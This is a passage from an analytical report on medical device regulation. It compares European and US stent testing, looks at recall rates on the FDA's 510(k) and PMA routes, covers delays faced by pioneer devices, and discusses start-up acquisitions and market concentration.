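| Stents in use at one hospital, average | 5 | 8 |
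| Stents with a published trial before launch | about 85% | 20% |
| Patients in those trials, median | 1,313 | 280 |
| Total length of those trials, median | 28 months | 19 months |

81% of the stent products sold in Europe never reached the United States. These were mostly minor products, making up only 23% of the stents that European doctors used. The rest reached the United States an average of 10 months after Europe. The average delay was 17 months for drug-eluting stents, the more advanced type, which release a drug to limit scar tissue.

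Trials in both regions usually followed each patient for about a year. US trials took longer mainly because they had to recruit more patients, which allows doctors to see smaller differences between stents. Suppose 10% of patients with one stent need a repeat procedure, compared with 5% with another. In a trial of 280 patients, half on each stent, doctors would expect 14 repeat procedures against 7, a gap that chance could easily produce. In a trial of 1,313, they would expect about 66 against 33, a gap that chance alone would produce less than once in a thousand trials.

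### Did doctors learn from the trials?

Grennan and Town could not observe what doctors believed about each stent, so they inferred it from which stents doctors used. When stents are new and evidence is thin, doctors overrate some and underrate others, so use varies more across stents than differences in quality would justify. As evidence arrives, doctors' opinions should move towards each stent's true quality, and the variation should shrink. Average use should also rise, because doctors prefer a stent they are sure about.

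European hospitals offered a way to test this because some stents on sale there were also in trials for FDA approval, while others were not. European heart specialists could follow the trial results at conferences and in journals. The table shows how much both groups were used over their first two years on sale. Use is the logarithm of the ratio between the share of patients who received a given stent and the share who had the diagnostic examination but received no stent.

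| European use | Stents in US trials | Other stents |
|---|---|---|
| Variation between stents at launch | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Variation after two years | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| Rise in average use | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Hospitals not using the stent at launch | 77% | 96% |
| Hospitals not using it after two years | 58% | 94% |

Stents in US trials and the other stents began with similar variation, so doctors had about as much to learn about each group. Two years later, the variation had more than halved for the stents in trials and barely changed for the others. Average use of the stents in trials rose about 2.7-fold.

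The contrast is weaker than Grennan and Town describe. They treat use of the other stents as flat, but it rose by about half, and the gap between the two groups' increases is only 1.6 times its standard error. The gap for the fall in variation is 1.4 times its standard error. Neither gap is statistically significant at the usual 5% level on its own. Their full statistical model, which also accounts for prices and differences between hospitals, gives stronger support. Its estimate of how much doctors learn from each month of US trials is 2.4 standard errors above zero.

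Several checks rule out other explanations. Use of the stents in US trials did not also climb after their US launch, as it should have if makers had promoted them more heavily. These stents started with about ten times as much use as the others, which gave doctors more experience with them. The pattern was nearly identical, though, when Grennan and Town compared only stents with similar early sales. High and low ratings also converged at about the same pace, whereas the poorly rated stents should have risen towards the rest if makers had run expensive trials to show confidence in their products.

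They also looked at the balloons that doctors use to widen arteries, which are Class II devices and face similar requirements in the United States and Europe. Balloons reached the two markets at about the same time, and doctors' use of them showed no sign of learning.

A trial can also lower doctors' opinion of a product. Johnson & Johnson bought a new stent called CoStar after small studies showed promising results. The large trial for the FDA then found it less effective than existing stents, and CoStar's share of the European market collapsed. Johnson & Johnson had not known how well the stent worked, even though it was an experienced buyer with every reason to investigate.

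### Weighing information against delay

To find out how much testing would be best, Grennan and Town built a model in which each trial patient reveals a little more about a stent's quality. If σ is the standard deviation of doctors' uncertainty and T is the number of months of trials beyond the European requirement, then

σ² = 1 / (10.4 + 18.8 + 1.61 × T)

The first number reflects what doctors know about new stents in general, the second what European testing adds, and the last what each month of a US trial adds. European testing is therefore worth nearly 12 months of US trials. Each additional month of a trial reduces σ by less. The first 12 months lower it from 0.19 to 0.14, and the next 12 only to 0.12.

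Doctors in the model choose the stent with the best expected quality after deductions for uncertainty and price. The next table holds prices and the range of stents fixed, so only the information changes. The last column shows how far stents fall short of doctors' expectations on average, on a scale where a stent procedure is worth about $5,000 to the patient. Stents fall short on average because doctors tend to choose the ones they have overrated.

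| Testing before sale | σ | Examined patients who receive a stent | Average shortfall per stent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 12.5% | $1,096 |
| European requirement | 0.19 | 24.0% | $560 |
| European plus 12 months | 0.14 | 27.9% | $348 |
| European plus 24 months | 0.12 | 29.7% | $252 |

Going from no testing to the European requirement nearly doubles the number of patients treated. The additional US testing has a smaller but still substantial effect.

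In the model, longer trials have two drawbacks that offset these gains. Each month of trials delays a new stent by a month and costs the maker $1.6 million, a figure from the 2010 industry survey. Working out exactly which firms would still enter was too complex, so Grennan and Town calculated two extreme cases. In the first, firms enter as if trials were free, so delay is the only drawback. In the second, each firm pays for its trials and expects all its rivals to enter anyway, which discourages too many firms. With 12 extra months of trials, 76 new stents enter over ten years in the first case and 32 in the second.

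Despite that difference, the best length of extra trial is almost the same, at 17 months and 16 months. The stents that drop out first tend to be those doctors rate lowest, so patients lose little without them. Compared with the European requirement alone, trials of the best length raise the benefit to buyers by 5.2% to 6.7% and the total benefit, which includes makers' profits, by 3.9% to 6.3%.

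Grennan and Town conclude that US policy was statistically indistinguishable from the best one. This fits drug-eluting stents well, since their 17-month delay matches the estimate. The 10-month average for all stents fits less well, falling within the margin of error in the pessimistic case (about 8 to 24 months) but below it in the generous case (about 13 to 21 months). If anything, the estimates suggest that US testing of ordinary stents was too short.

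European patients would also have gained from more testing, but by less than those figures, because they already benefited from what US trials showed. When Grennan and Town account for that information, longer European trials raise the total benefit by only 1.0% to 2.7%, and the lower figure is not distinguishable from zero. If the United States had dropped its additional testing, the total benefit in Europe would have fallen by 6.4%, so Europe's lighter requirements worked as well as they did partly because US requirements were stricter. Interviewed for TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*, the researcher Thomas Hwang drew a similar lesson from their work, that European doctors seem to wait for US results before recommending a device.

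### What the stent study cannot show

Both regions required similar evidence on engineering, manufacturing and basic safety. The study therefore measures the value of learning how well a stent works, and it cannot show what would happen if a regulator dropped safety testing or made it stricter.

The model also takes the list of invented stents as given, so a stricter rule can stop a firm from launching a stent that has already been invented but cannot discourage new inventions. In reality, a firm that expects an expensive trial may never begin the research. This could matter a great deal for stents, because their benefit to patients grew through wider variety and a fixed cost is most likely to deter specialised products. Rogers found that patenting more than doubled after the FDA moved device types from Class III to Class II, which suggests that the effect can be large. Accounting for lost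 inventions would make the best trial length shorter than 16 months, though nobody has estimated by how much.

Applying the results to the United States also requires assuming that American doctors value and learn about stents as European doctors do. The model leaves out the cost of building a US sales force, and that cost, rather than the FDA, may have kept some stents sold in Europe out of the US market.

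The MDR also differs somewhat from the policy that Grennan and Town recommended. They modelled longer trials for new stents, and such trials produce information that doctors use. Much of the MDR's burden falls on products that have been sold for years, and renewing their certificates may give doctors little information.

Their conclusion also differs from the economist Sam Peltzman's well-known 1973 estimate that a 1962 US law requiring drug makers to prove their drugs worked had left patients worse off. Grennan and Town point out that Peltzman studied a different product and period, and did not ask how much testing would be best.

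### Recalls on the two American routes

Data on most devices are less detailed than those on stents, so researchers have used recalls, in which a maker corrects a faulty device or takes it off the market. A Class I recall involves a reasonable probability of serious harm or death, while a Class II recall generally involves temporary or reversible harm. US manufacturers began between 736 and 865 recalls a year from 2020 to 2024, according to government figures in Stanford Law School's *The Growing Use of the FDA Breakthrough Devices Program and Recalls* (2026).

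Early studies seemed to favour the PMA. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a literature review, describes an analysis of the 113 most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009, of which 71% involved devices with a 510(k). But the great majority of devices have a 510(k), so they would account for most recalls even if they were safer than the rest.

Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) corrected for this in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* by taking every device that the FDA cleared or approved from 2008 to 2017 and following it until the end of 2019.

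| | 510(k) | PMA |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Recalled at least once | 10.7% | 27.1% |
| At least one Class I recall | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| Chance of any recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |
| Chance of a Class I recall within nine years | 0.9% | 5.8% |

At any given time after launch, a PMA device was 2.7 times as likely as a 510(k) device to have its first recall, and 7.3 times as likely to have its first Class I recall. But 97% of the recalls involved 510(k) devices, because there were so many more of them.

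PMA devices are riskier to begin with, so comparing them with 510(k) devices mixes the effect of review with the effect of the device and doesn't show that clinical trials make devices dangerous. The Class I figures are especially misleading. Among the recalls in the study, 19.4% of those for PMA devices were Class I, compared with 5.2% of those for 510(k) devices. But a fault in a pacemaker can kill, whereas the same fault in a powered wheelchair usually strands someone, so even equally reliable products would have different rates of Class I recall. PMA devices are also monitored more after sale, which brings more faults to light.

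The gap between the routes depends heavily on the kind of medicine, as Dubin and colleagues' counts by specialty show.

| Specialty | 510(k) devices recalled | PMA devices recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular | 474 of 3,785 (12.5%) | 38 of 115 (33.0%) |
| Microbiology | 81 of 718 (11.3%) | 8 of 41 (19.5%) |
| Pathology | 14 of 80 (17.5%) | 8 of 32 (25.0%) |
| Orthopaedics | 578 of 5,375 (10.8%) | 1 of 24 (4.2%) |

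Heart devices make up just over a third of the PMA group but account for 11 of the 16 PMA devices with a Class I recall. The order reverses in orthopaedics, though with only 24 PMA devices there, this could be chance.

The two routes also differ in what counts as one device. A maker that significantly changes a 510(k) device files a new 510(k), and the new version counts as another device. A maker that changes a PMA device files a supplement, and the FDA records any later recall under the original approval. Suppose each version of a product has an independent 3% chance of recall. A PMA device with ten versions has a 26% chance of at least one recall, while each of ten separate 510(k) devices has a 3% chance. Some PMA devices have dozens of supplements, often with weak clinical data or none. RAPS's *Higher recall risk for PMA approved devices* describes a later study recommending that the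 FDA reconsider how it approves them.

Recalls are an imperfect measure of harm. Bayer withdrew Essure, a sterilisation implant that had raised major safety concerns, without a formal recall. DePuy's metal-on-metal hip replacement did great damage, but its recall was only Class II. A surgical stapler that reached the market in the same year had a Class I recall, though it had far less effect on patients.

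Comparisons between Europe and the United States have similar problems. Boston Consulting Group reports cited by Grennan and Town found no difference in recalls among devices sold in both markets. The FDA replied with 12 devices that Europe had approved and it had not, four of which had seriously harmed patients, but the agency chose these examples itself. *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2016) examined a broader sample of 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices. Those that Europe approved first had more safety alerts and recalls, according to Fierce Biotech's *Devices first approved in EU more likely to encounter safety issues*. This is consistent with a benefit from US review, but it could also happen if makers took their less proven products to Europe first.

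### Flaws that pass from one device to the next

A new device can copy an unnoticed flaw from its predicate and still pass a 510(k) review. For example, if a pump has a weak alarm, a new pump with the same alarm is equivalent to it. Prolapse mesh reached patients in a similar way.

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), a study in *JAMA*, examined how often recalled devices are linked to other recalled devices through predicates. It started with 156 devices that had a 510(k) and a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 whose predicates could be identified, 56 (44%) had used a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. In total, 104 of the 156 devices had served as predicates for 265 later ones, and 50 of the 104 had at least one descendant with a Class I recall. Devices with a recalled predicate were 6.4 times as likely as matched devices to have a Class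 I recall (confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

Few makers cite a predicate that is under recall, though the rules allow it and don't require them to tell the FDA about the recall. In *Association between regulatory submission characteristics*, a study led by Alexander Everhart, 93.9% of 35,176 devices relied only on predicates with no ongoing recall, and fewer than 1% cited three or more that were under recall. The devices citing three or more were about 81% more likely to be recalled than devices with no recalled predicates, according to Medical Xpress (2023). Devices that cited many predicates, or newer ones, also had more recalls.

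According to the National Center for Health Research's *An FDA pathway to clear medical devices puts patients at risk*, the FDA answered that there had been fewer than 150 such serious recalls in five years, while more than 120,000 devices had used the route. That rate is low, but the average for all 510(k) devices understates the risk to a patient whose ventilator belongs to the risky group. If matched devices face the average nine-year chance of a Class I recall for a 510(k) device, 0.9%, the risky group's chance is 6.4 times that, or about 6%, roughly the same as for a PMA device. Diana Zuckerman, the centre's president, argued that the risky group is easy to identify.

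It is less clear whether the predicate *causes* the later recall. A critic quoted in RAPS (2023) objected that a recall may follow a change made to a product after clearance and have nothing to do with the original design. The company could also explain the link, since a firm with poor quality control may use its own faulty device as the predicate for its next one. Some types of device also fail more often than others. Matching should remove part of this last problem, but none of the published figures separates inherited design flaws from careless manufacturing. The distinction affects the remedy, because barring recalled predicates would stop firms from copying bad designs but would not improve their quality control.

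The Institute of Medicine recommended in 2011 that the FDA phase out the 510(k), but the agency kept it. Europe has a similar problem, because makers there can support a high-risk device with evidence from a comparable one. *Gaps in the evidence underpinning high-risk medical devices in Europe* reports that some of this evidence comes from devices that makers have withdrawn or that are known to be unsafe. The EU's proposed reform would encourage makers to borrow more evidence this way, and *How to Make Medical Device Registry Data Fit for Purpose* warns that new high-risk implants could then enter the market with no clinical evidence of their own.

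### Why trials miss many faults

If clinical evidence made high-risk devices safer, those with stronger evidence should have fewer recalls. Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues (2026), in *Premarket clinical evidence strength and recalls of high-risk therapeutic medical devices*, looked for this pattern among 193 devices that the FDA approved through the PMA route from 2014 to 2023. Craven (2026), in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, reports that 35% of them had a serious recall by July 2025 and 10% had a Class I recall. Mooghali and colleagues found few features of the devices, their trials or their review that predicted which devices were recalled.

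The clearest predictor of a Class I recall was whether the device supported or sustained life. Makers issued one for 23.3% of such devices and 4.5% of the others. The rate also varied with trial design. It was 33.3% for devices whose main study had no comparison group, 12.4% where the study used an outside or historical comparison, and 6.3% where patients on another treatment took part at the same time. That is some evidence that better trials screen out worse devices, but only 20 devices had a Class I recall, so a few products could account for the pattern. With so few recalls, the study could also easily have missed other real effects. Among 903 AI-enabled devices, by contrast, Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) found more recalls where information on clinical studies was missing.

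About 72% of the recalls had causes that were present before approval, most often in the design, but the trials did not find them. One reason is that pivotal studies followed patients for a median of six to nine months, while the median recall came 2.6 years after approval. Another is that serious faults are often rare. A trial of 1,313 patients has a 73% chance of including at least one case of a fault that affects one patient in 1,000, and a 12% chance if the fault affects one in 10,000. With 280 patients, the chances are 24% and 3%. A single case would also rarely convince anyone that the device was to blame.

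Trials are much better at showing how well a device works on average, which is what Grennan and Town measured. But this too depends on the quality of the trial, and stents are an unusually good case. An older study that Dubin and colleagues cite found that only 27% of the studies behind cardiovascular PMAs were randomised, and 14% had any blinding. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* reports that between 20% and 51% of the studies behind high-risk cardiovascular devices remained unpublished, so doctors could learn little from them.

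### Which devices gain most from testing before sale

Grennan and Town varied the assumptions in their model to see when longer trials are worthwhile. The lower figure in each row below usually comes from a pessimistic assumption about entry, and the higher figure from an optimistic one.

| Assumption | Best extra trial length (months) | Gain to buyers |
|---|---|---|
| As estimated for stents | 16–17 | 5.2–6.7% |
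| New products vary half as much in quality | 1–5 | 0.1–0.2% |
| New products vary twice as much in quality | 19 | 12.1–13.7% |
| Trials are a fifth as informative | 0–1 | 0.0–0.1% |
| Trials are five times as informative | 10–12 | 14.2–15.3% |
| Trials cost five times as much | 7–17 | 1.7–6.7% |
| No stents are on sale yet | 7–8 | 5.4–6.1% |

The value of a trial depends most on how much new products in a category differ in quality. When they are much alike, a trial mostly confirms what doctors already expect and loses nearly all its value. This is probably true of ventilator tubing and most soft contact lenses. Rogers accepts the case for intensive review of high-risk, groundbreaking devices but doubts it for mature ones that change in small steps. The model supports that distinction, but an old type of device can still vary in quality, as stents did even though they had been on the US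 market for a decade when the study period began.

In the model, the best trial length for a device with no predecessor is about half the usual length (last row), because patients who wait have nothing comparable to use in the meantime. Cost matters most for devices with few patients, where the loss of makers can outweigh the benefit of even good information.

Learning after sale could also replace some testing before sale. Grennan and Town found no sign that European doctors learned from using stents, apparently because nobody systematically linked each stent to how its patients fared. Their margin of error allows for ordinary use teaching up to about a quarter as much as trials do. If ordinary use taught as much as trials, at no extra cost, they estimate that the best policy would require no trials beyond the European ones. Total benefit would be 15% to 18% higher, worth up to $576 million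 a year in the United States. That gain is an upper limit because doctors do not assign stents at random, so a stent they reserve for the sickest patients would look worse than it is.

Collecting such data would also help detect faults that are rare or slow to appear, which trials miss, and Mooghali and colleagues recommend that hospitals record each device's unique identifier for this reason. Part of a maker's cost would rise with sales and come after revenue had begun, so it should deter entry less than a trial before sale. The cost may still drive some makers out, as the FDA's study orders for prolapse mesh may have done.

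## Which kinds of firms does approval keep out?

In Grennan and Town's model, the first device of its kind should have a shorter trial, but the FDA tended to take longer to review such devices. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, found that the first firm to seek approval for a new type of high-risk device waited 7.2 months (34%) longer than the first firm to follow it. This delay adds to the cost of going first, and small firms seem to do so less often.

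### The pioneer's delay

Ariel Stern, a health economist then at Harvard, described the method most fully in her doctoral thesis, *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (2014). The data cover 847 original PMAs filed between 1977 and 2007 and approved by the FDA. They fall into 249 product codes, the FDA's labels for narrow device types such as drug-eluting stents or silicone breast implants. Within each code, Stern ranked the devices by application date and counted the months from application to approval, which averaged 18.1. She left out later applications because the slowest might still have been pending, and including only those already approved would have biased the sample towards quick approvals.

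Stern then compared approval times while holding constant the firm, the medical specialty, the year, any priority status and the number of approvals the firm already had. Each later device in the order was approved about 1% faster. In the same calculation for 693 drugs, each later drug for a disease took about 2% longer.

Only the first device in a product code took longer to approve. When Stern dropped the first devices from the sample, the order of the rest made no reliable difference to approval times. The main estimate compares each pioneer with the first device whose maker applied after the pioneer's approval. The reported 34% is a difference of 0.34 on a logarithmic scale, which means pioneers took about 40% longer.

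Stern compares devices within the same specialty rather than the same product code, so the comparison includes pioneers that nobody followed, some of which may have been unusually hard to review. The count also starts at the application, so it leaves out any time pioneers lose working out what kind of trial to run. Rising and Moscovitch (2015), in *Characteristics of Pivotal Trials and FDA Review of Innovative Devices*, looked at 27 devices that addressed an unmet need and found that their main trials lasted a median of three years.

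Drugs differ for two reasons. The FDA has more reason to hurry with the first treatment for a disease, because patients' groups press for its approval, and it knows in advance what a drug application should contain. Drug makers normally run three phases of randomised trials, and patients take most drugs in one of a few ways. Devices range from pacemakers to breast implants, and the law lets makers support them with many kinds of study, including some with no matched comparison group. For a new type of device, neither the firm nor the reviewer may know which study will be enough.

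### What the delay costs

Stern calculated the cost of the delay as the return investors miss while their money is tied up. Firms surveyed by Makower and colleagues spent an average of $94 million on a PMA device. If investors could earn 11.5% a year elsewhere, tying up that sum for 7.2 months costs about $6.5 million. Stern puts the cost at $6.7 million or more, just over 7% of the $94 million.

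That leaves out wages and rent, which weigh most on firms with a single product. Firms in the survey spent $750,000 a month while seeking permission for a trial. At that rate, 7.2 months would cost another $5.4 million and bring the total to about 13% of the development cost.

Stern also estimated that the delay costs a pioneer about 8% of a device's lifetime revenue, but this figure is much weaker. It is based on Medtronic, the world's largest device company, which earned 38% of its 2013 revenue from products introduced in the previous three years. That share describes one company's mix of products, not how a single device's sales spread over its life. The delay looks more serious when compared with the pioneer's head start. Pioneers had the market to themselves for an average of 3.8 years before the FDA approved a second device, or 2.8 years for heart devices. The 7.2-month delay is 16%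 of the overall average and 21% of the average for heart devices.

The delay may be shorter today. PMA applications from fiscal 2023 took 302 days on average, a little over half as long as those in Stern's sample. If pioneers still wait longer by the same proportion, their extra wait would now be three or four months.

### Unfamiliar technology or unclear requirements?

Stern used heart devices to test whether reviewers need more time to understand something new, because the FDA sometimes gives a new product code to a variation on a familiar machine. The agency first approved an implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms, in the 1980s. From 1997 it put some later models, such as those with two electrodes in the heart instead of one, under new codes. The first devices in the new codes still took longer to approve, even though reviewers knew the technology by then.

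To check whether this held generally, Stern sorted heart devices into eight groups by function, such as stents, pacemakers and replacement valves, each containing several codes. Being first in a code delayed a device by 5.3 months, but being first in a group added no measurable delay. If unfamiliar technology were the cause, the first device in a group would have been slow and the first devices in its later codes would not. The Washington Diplomat's *Too Slow or Too Sloppy Medical Devices Want Faster FDA Approval* reports that Stern concluded the cause was administrative, "something in the classification process".

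With only eight groups, though, at most eight devices were first in their group. The estimated effect of being first was −1.1 months, with a standard error of 5.6, so the data are consistent with anything from a 12-month saving to a 10-month delay. This is good evidence that a new code brings delay even when the technology is familiar, but unfamiliar technology could also cause delay.

Stern's preferred explanation is uncertainty about what an application should contain. Acorn Cardiovascular, which made a device to shrink enlarged hearts, thought it was close to approval in 2002. The FDA then recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost $30 million. CardioMEMS tested a heart-failure monitor on 550 patients and reported 28% fewer hospital stays for heart failure among those whose doctors could see the readings. It applied for approval in December 2010, but the FDA's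 advisers worried about bias in the analysis, and the agency had still not decided nearly three years later.

If unclear requirements cause the delay, approval should speed up once the FDA publishes them. Stern looked at four guidance documents on heart devices, which together cover nine product codes.

| Guidance on | Published | Approval time before (months) | Approval time after (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
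| Drug-eluting stents | March 2008 | 15.4 | 8.8 |
| Catheter ablation devices | August 2008 | 14.3 | 9.4 |
| Heart valves | January 2010 | 11.8 | 9.0 |
| Other stents | April 2010 | 13.5 | 8.0 |

The FDA may have issued guidance for device types that were already getting faster approvals, so Stern matched each device with two similar heart devices whose types had no guidance. With this matching, the estimated reduction in approval time was 6.1 months, or 41%. Two other methods gave reductions of 8 to 10 months.

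The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is uncertain. Only 15 devices in the sample came after the guidance. Their makers applied after 2007, in years that Stern had left out of the main sample because slow applications might be missing. If they are, approvals after the guidance could look faster than they were.

Guidance also tends to arrive too late for the pioneer. By the time the FDA published its criteria for drug-eluting stents, makers had applied for approval of five and the agency had approved four. Stern therefore recommends publishing guidance earlier and meeting firms before they apply. That would take a lot of work. At a workshop recorded in the Institute of Medicine's *The Medical Device Industry Innovation Ecosystem* (2010), David Feigal, a former head of the FDA's device centre, said that more than 1,000 groups of devices needed guidance, and that it was hard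 to write guidance that would stay relevant as the science changed.

Device makers in Europe face similar uncertainty. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745*, which applied Stern's distinction to medical software, found that lack of knowledge can keep firms, especially start-ups, out of the market.

### Are small firms less likely to go first?

Stern expected small firms to avoid going first, because a long wait costs them more. To test this, she classed a heart device maker as small if it was not publicly traded, had annual revenue of $500 million or less, and did not belong to a larger company. She counted these firms in three ways, depending on what happened to them later.

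| Firms counted as small | Share of pioneers | Share of followers | Probability of such a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small at least a year before applying | 17.2% | 23.0% | 32% |
| As above, without those bought within five years of applying | 10.3% | 19.4% | 7% |
| Never listed, large or part of a larger company | 6.9% | 14.3% | 8% |

Small firms made up a smaller share of pioneers than of followers on every count. The first row is the fairest test of who chose to go first, and the gap there could easily be due to chance. The gap becomes clearer only after removing firms that larger companies bought. By these figures, larger companies bought about 40% of the small pioneers within five years, compared with about 16% of the small followers. The heart devices fell into only 55 codes, so the first row represents about ten small pioneers and the last about four. With so few firms, the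 data support two explanations about equally well, that small firms avoid going first and that small pioneers tend to sell to larger companies.

A comparison with drugs favours Stern's explanation. Small firms made up 36.4% to 54.5% of drug pioneers, according to FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*, and drug pioneers face no extra delay. But the two industries differ in many other ways.

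Other things could also explain a shortage of small pioneers. If a start-up sold its design well before the application, the buyer would file, and the data would show a large firm. Small firms may also expect trouble getting insurers to pay. RAPS (2023) describes a study of new devices in which small manufacturers had a 19.4% chance of at least nominal Medicare coverage within five years of FDA approval, far lower than for other manufacturers. At the 2010 workshop, Makower put the average cost of taking a device from concept to insurers' payment at $73 million for a 510(k) and $136 million for a PMA. Both are $42 million above the survey's totals, which stop at the FDA's decision. That $42 million would remain even if the FDA approved every device immediately. It is probably a bigger obstacle for pioneers, because insurers have not yet decided whether to pay for a new type of device.

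Makower also said that most venture capitalists avoid projects that need a PMA. Their reluctance may well keep small firms out of Class III, but it can't by itself explain Stern's gap, because the followers needed a PMA too.

Rogers found that inexperienced firms responded most, in percentage terms, to easier requirements. The finding supports part of this account, but it concerns the cost of approval in general, not the extra cost of going first.

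### How approval shapes what firms build

A firm can avoid the pioneer's delay by designing a device that resembles one already on sale. Makower told the 2010 workshop that 510(k) products generally involve little new science, though he argued that many small improvements can add up to a large one. A device that differs too much from its predicate may be sent to the PMA route partway through, which could add $28 million in costs. The lighter review therefore also encourages firms to keep their designs close to existing devices.

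Firms can also claim less for a product. Feigal told the same workshop that a "tool" claim, which states what a device does without naming the patients it is for, needs less evidence than a clinical claim. For example, a firm might ask the FDA to clear a heated probe for destroying soft tissue, without mentioning liver cancer. Laboratory tests might be enough for that claim, but a claim to treat cancer would probably need a trial. Doctors could still use the probe on tumours, and Feigal noted a concern that devices could reach the market this way without enough information about their use.

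Before the MDR, firms could also launch in Europe first. Issues in Science and Technology's *Medical Devices*, a polemic against the FDA, complained that US researchers often merely validated pioneering work done there. Until recently, the evidence that delays under the MDR reduce innovation came mostly from firms' own reports, according to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a review that describes a 2026 economic model of these delays. In the model, certification uses up part of a patent's life because the patent term runs from the date of filing, and adding three years of protection for Class III devices would raise development effort aimed at the EU by about 13%. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, but losing patent life to certification would hurt any firm that relies on patents.

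A firm can also wait for others to go first. Economic theory predicts this when rules are unclear and firms cannot recover their investment, as Kwon, Youtie and colleagues (2022) note in *How does regulatory uncertainty shape the innovation process*. Stern's result gives device makers another reason to wait, since followers get a faster review as well as a proven market.

### Selling to a larger company

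Many start-ups never build a lasting business of their own, because a larger company buys them. In Stern's data, the heart device maker Irvine Biomedical applied in 2004 for FDA approval of a catheter that treats abnormal heart rhythms. St. Jude Medical, a much larger company, bought the firm the same year, and the FDA approved the catheter in 2005.

A gap in approval costs encourages newcomers to sell to experienced firms. If an experienced firm can get a device approved for $50 million and a newcomer needs $94 million, as in the free-entry example, a sale before the approval work begins saves $44 million, which buyer and seller can share. The buyer's sales force and experience with large-scale production would be reasons to sell even without an approval rule, so the number of these sales does not measure the effect of regulation.

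Recent figures confirm that investors get their money back mainly through acquisitions. Citeline's *2025 Deal making Roundup* counts 60 acquisitions of device companies in 2025, up from 57 in 2024, with a total value of $58.8 billion. Two deals accounted for more than $41 billion, according to J.P. Morgan's *Q4 2025 Medtech Licensing and Venture Report* (2025), so the others averaged about $300 million. The best count of start-up exits comes from digital health, which overlaps only partly with devices. Galen Growth (2026) found that 268 of the 282 digital health exits between January 2025 and June 2026, or 95%, were acquisitions.

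Medtronic alone made several purchases in 2026. In June it finished buying Scientia Vascular, a private maker of guidewires and catheters for blood vessels in the brain (Hodson, 2026, *Medtronic Completes Acquisition of Scientia Vascular*). In July it paid $650 million for SPR Therapeutics, which treats pain by stimulating nerves (Cortigiano, 2026, *Medtronic closes $650M deal for peripheral nerve stimulation company*). In November it agreed to buy Contego Medical, which develops treatments for the carotid arteries in the neck (Ortho Spine News, 2026, *Medtronic to acquire Contego Medical, expanding access to next-generation carotid therapies*).

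Investors' money has shifted towards more mature companies. *The Medtech VC Paradox* (DeGagne, 2025) describes fewer venture deals and slower exits alongside a surge in growth capital, which goes to companies that are already expanding. The average device financing rose from about $42 million in 2024 to $69 million in 2025, according to Citeline. PwC's *Medtech* (2026) reports that venture funding for start-ups remains constrained and that stock market listings are an unreliable alternative. These trends fit the idea that small firms struggle to pay for a long approval, but interest rates and insurers' decisions also affect funding, and none of these reports measures the FDA's effect separately.

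Whether the sale of a device company reduces the number of independent developers depends on who buys it. Suppose five firms have equal shares of the market for a device, giving an HHI of 2,000. If a company from outside that market buys one of them, there are still five competitors. If one of the other four buys it, there are four, and the HHI rises to 2,800 even though all five products remain on sale. The Federal Trade Commission raised a concern of this kind when it challenged Edwards Lifesciences' purchase of JenaValve, another developer of heart valves. But blocking sales can also reduce the number of developers, because investors who expect no buyer may not fund a start-up.

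A start-up may also lose some of its independence before it is sold. PitchBook's *Q2 2025 Medtech VC and PE Trends Preview* (2025) reports that Boston Scientific paid $664 million for the shares it did not already own in Bolt Medical, which develops a laser-based treatment for diseased arteries. The deal valued Bolt at $897 million, so Boston Scientific had owned about a quarter of it.

Over 13 years, larger firms bought only two of the 20 new spinal-implant makers that Rogers followed. All 20 had used the 510(k) route. Larger firms bought about 40% of Stern's small heart device pioneers, which all needed a PMA, within five years. Both samples are small and the devices differ, but the contrast suggests that FDA records overstate the number of independent developers most for the devices that are most expensive to approve.

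## How much of the concentration in device markets comes from approval?

Most device makers are small, but buyers of a particular device often have few sellers to choose from. Of 6,007 US device firms in 2002, 3,725 had fewer than 20 employees and only 150 had more than 500, according to Department of Commerce figures in the Institute of Medicine's workshop report. The industry has room for so many firms because it consists of many separate markets, some of them tiny. Gelijns, Rosenberg and Laubach, in *Implantable and Surgical Medical Devices*, put the 1991 market for vascular probes at less than $10 million and the market for carotid shunts, which keep blood flowing to the brain during surgery on a neck artery, at about $30 million. Markets that small would have few sellers even if approval were free, because each seller would still have to pay for development and a sales force.

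### Sellers in single markets

Sales figures by device type are mostly private, so some of the best public evidence comes from merger reviews. When Zimmer bought Biomet in 2015, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that they were two of only three substantial US sellers of partial knee replacements and of elbow replacements, and two of four significant sellers of bone cement.

The Capitol Forum's *Four Years After OTC Hearing Aid Rule, Competition in Hearing Aid Market* (2026) quotes an estimate that five companies hold 84% of the US hearing aid market and about 90% of the world market. The estimate comes from the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against corporate concentration.

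| US market | Main sellers | HHI if they had equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Partial knee replacements, before the Zimmer deal | 3 | about 3,330 |
| Elbow replacements, before the Zimmer deal | 3 | about 3,330 |
| Bone cement, before the Zimmer deal | 4 | 2,500 |
| Hearing aids, 2026 | 5, with 84% between them | about 1,410 |

These figures would be higher if market shares were unequal. The researcher Charlotte Davies found that two companies dominated the hip implant market in England and Wales from 2005 to 2018. Apart from a merger between the third and fourth largest suppliers, no significant firm entered or left in that time.

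The leading firms can still compete hard with each other. Zimmer Biomet's worldwide knee sales were 85% larger than Stryker's in 2016 but only 30% larger in 2024, according to ORTHOWORLD's *Zimmer Biomet U.S. Knee and Hip Replacement Sales*. For more than a decade, Johnson & Johnson led the market for devices that treat abnormal heart rhythms. After the FDA approved Boston Scientific's FARAWAVE catheter in 2024, the catheter reached more than twice the share of the next product, Medical Device Network reports. Davies makes a similar point about hips, that a concentrated market can be competitive.

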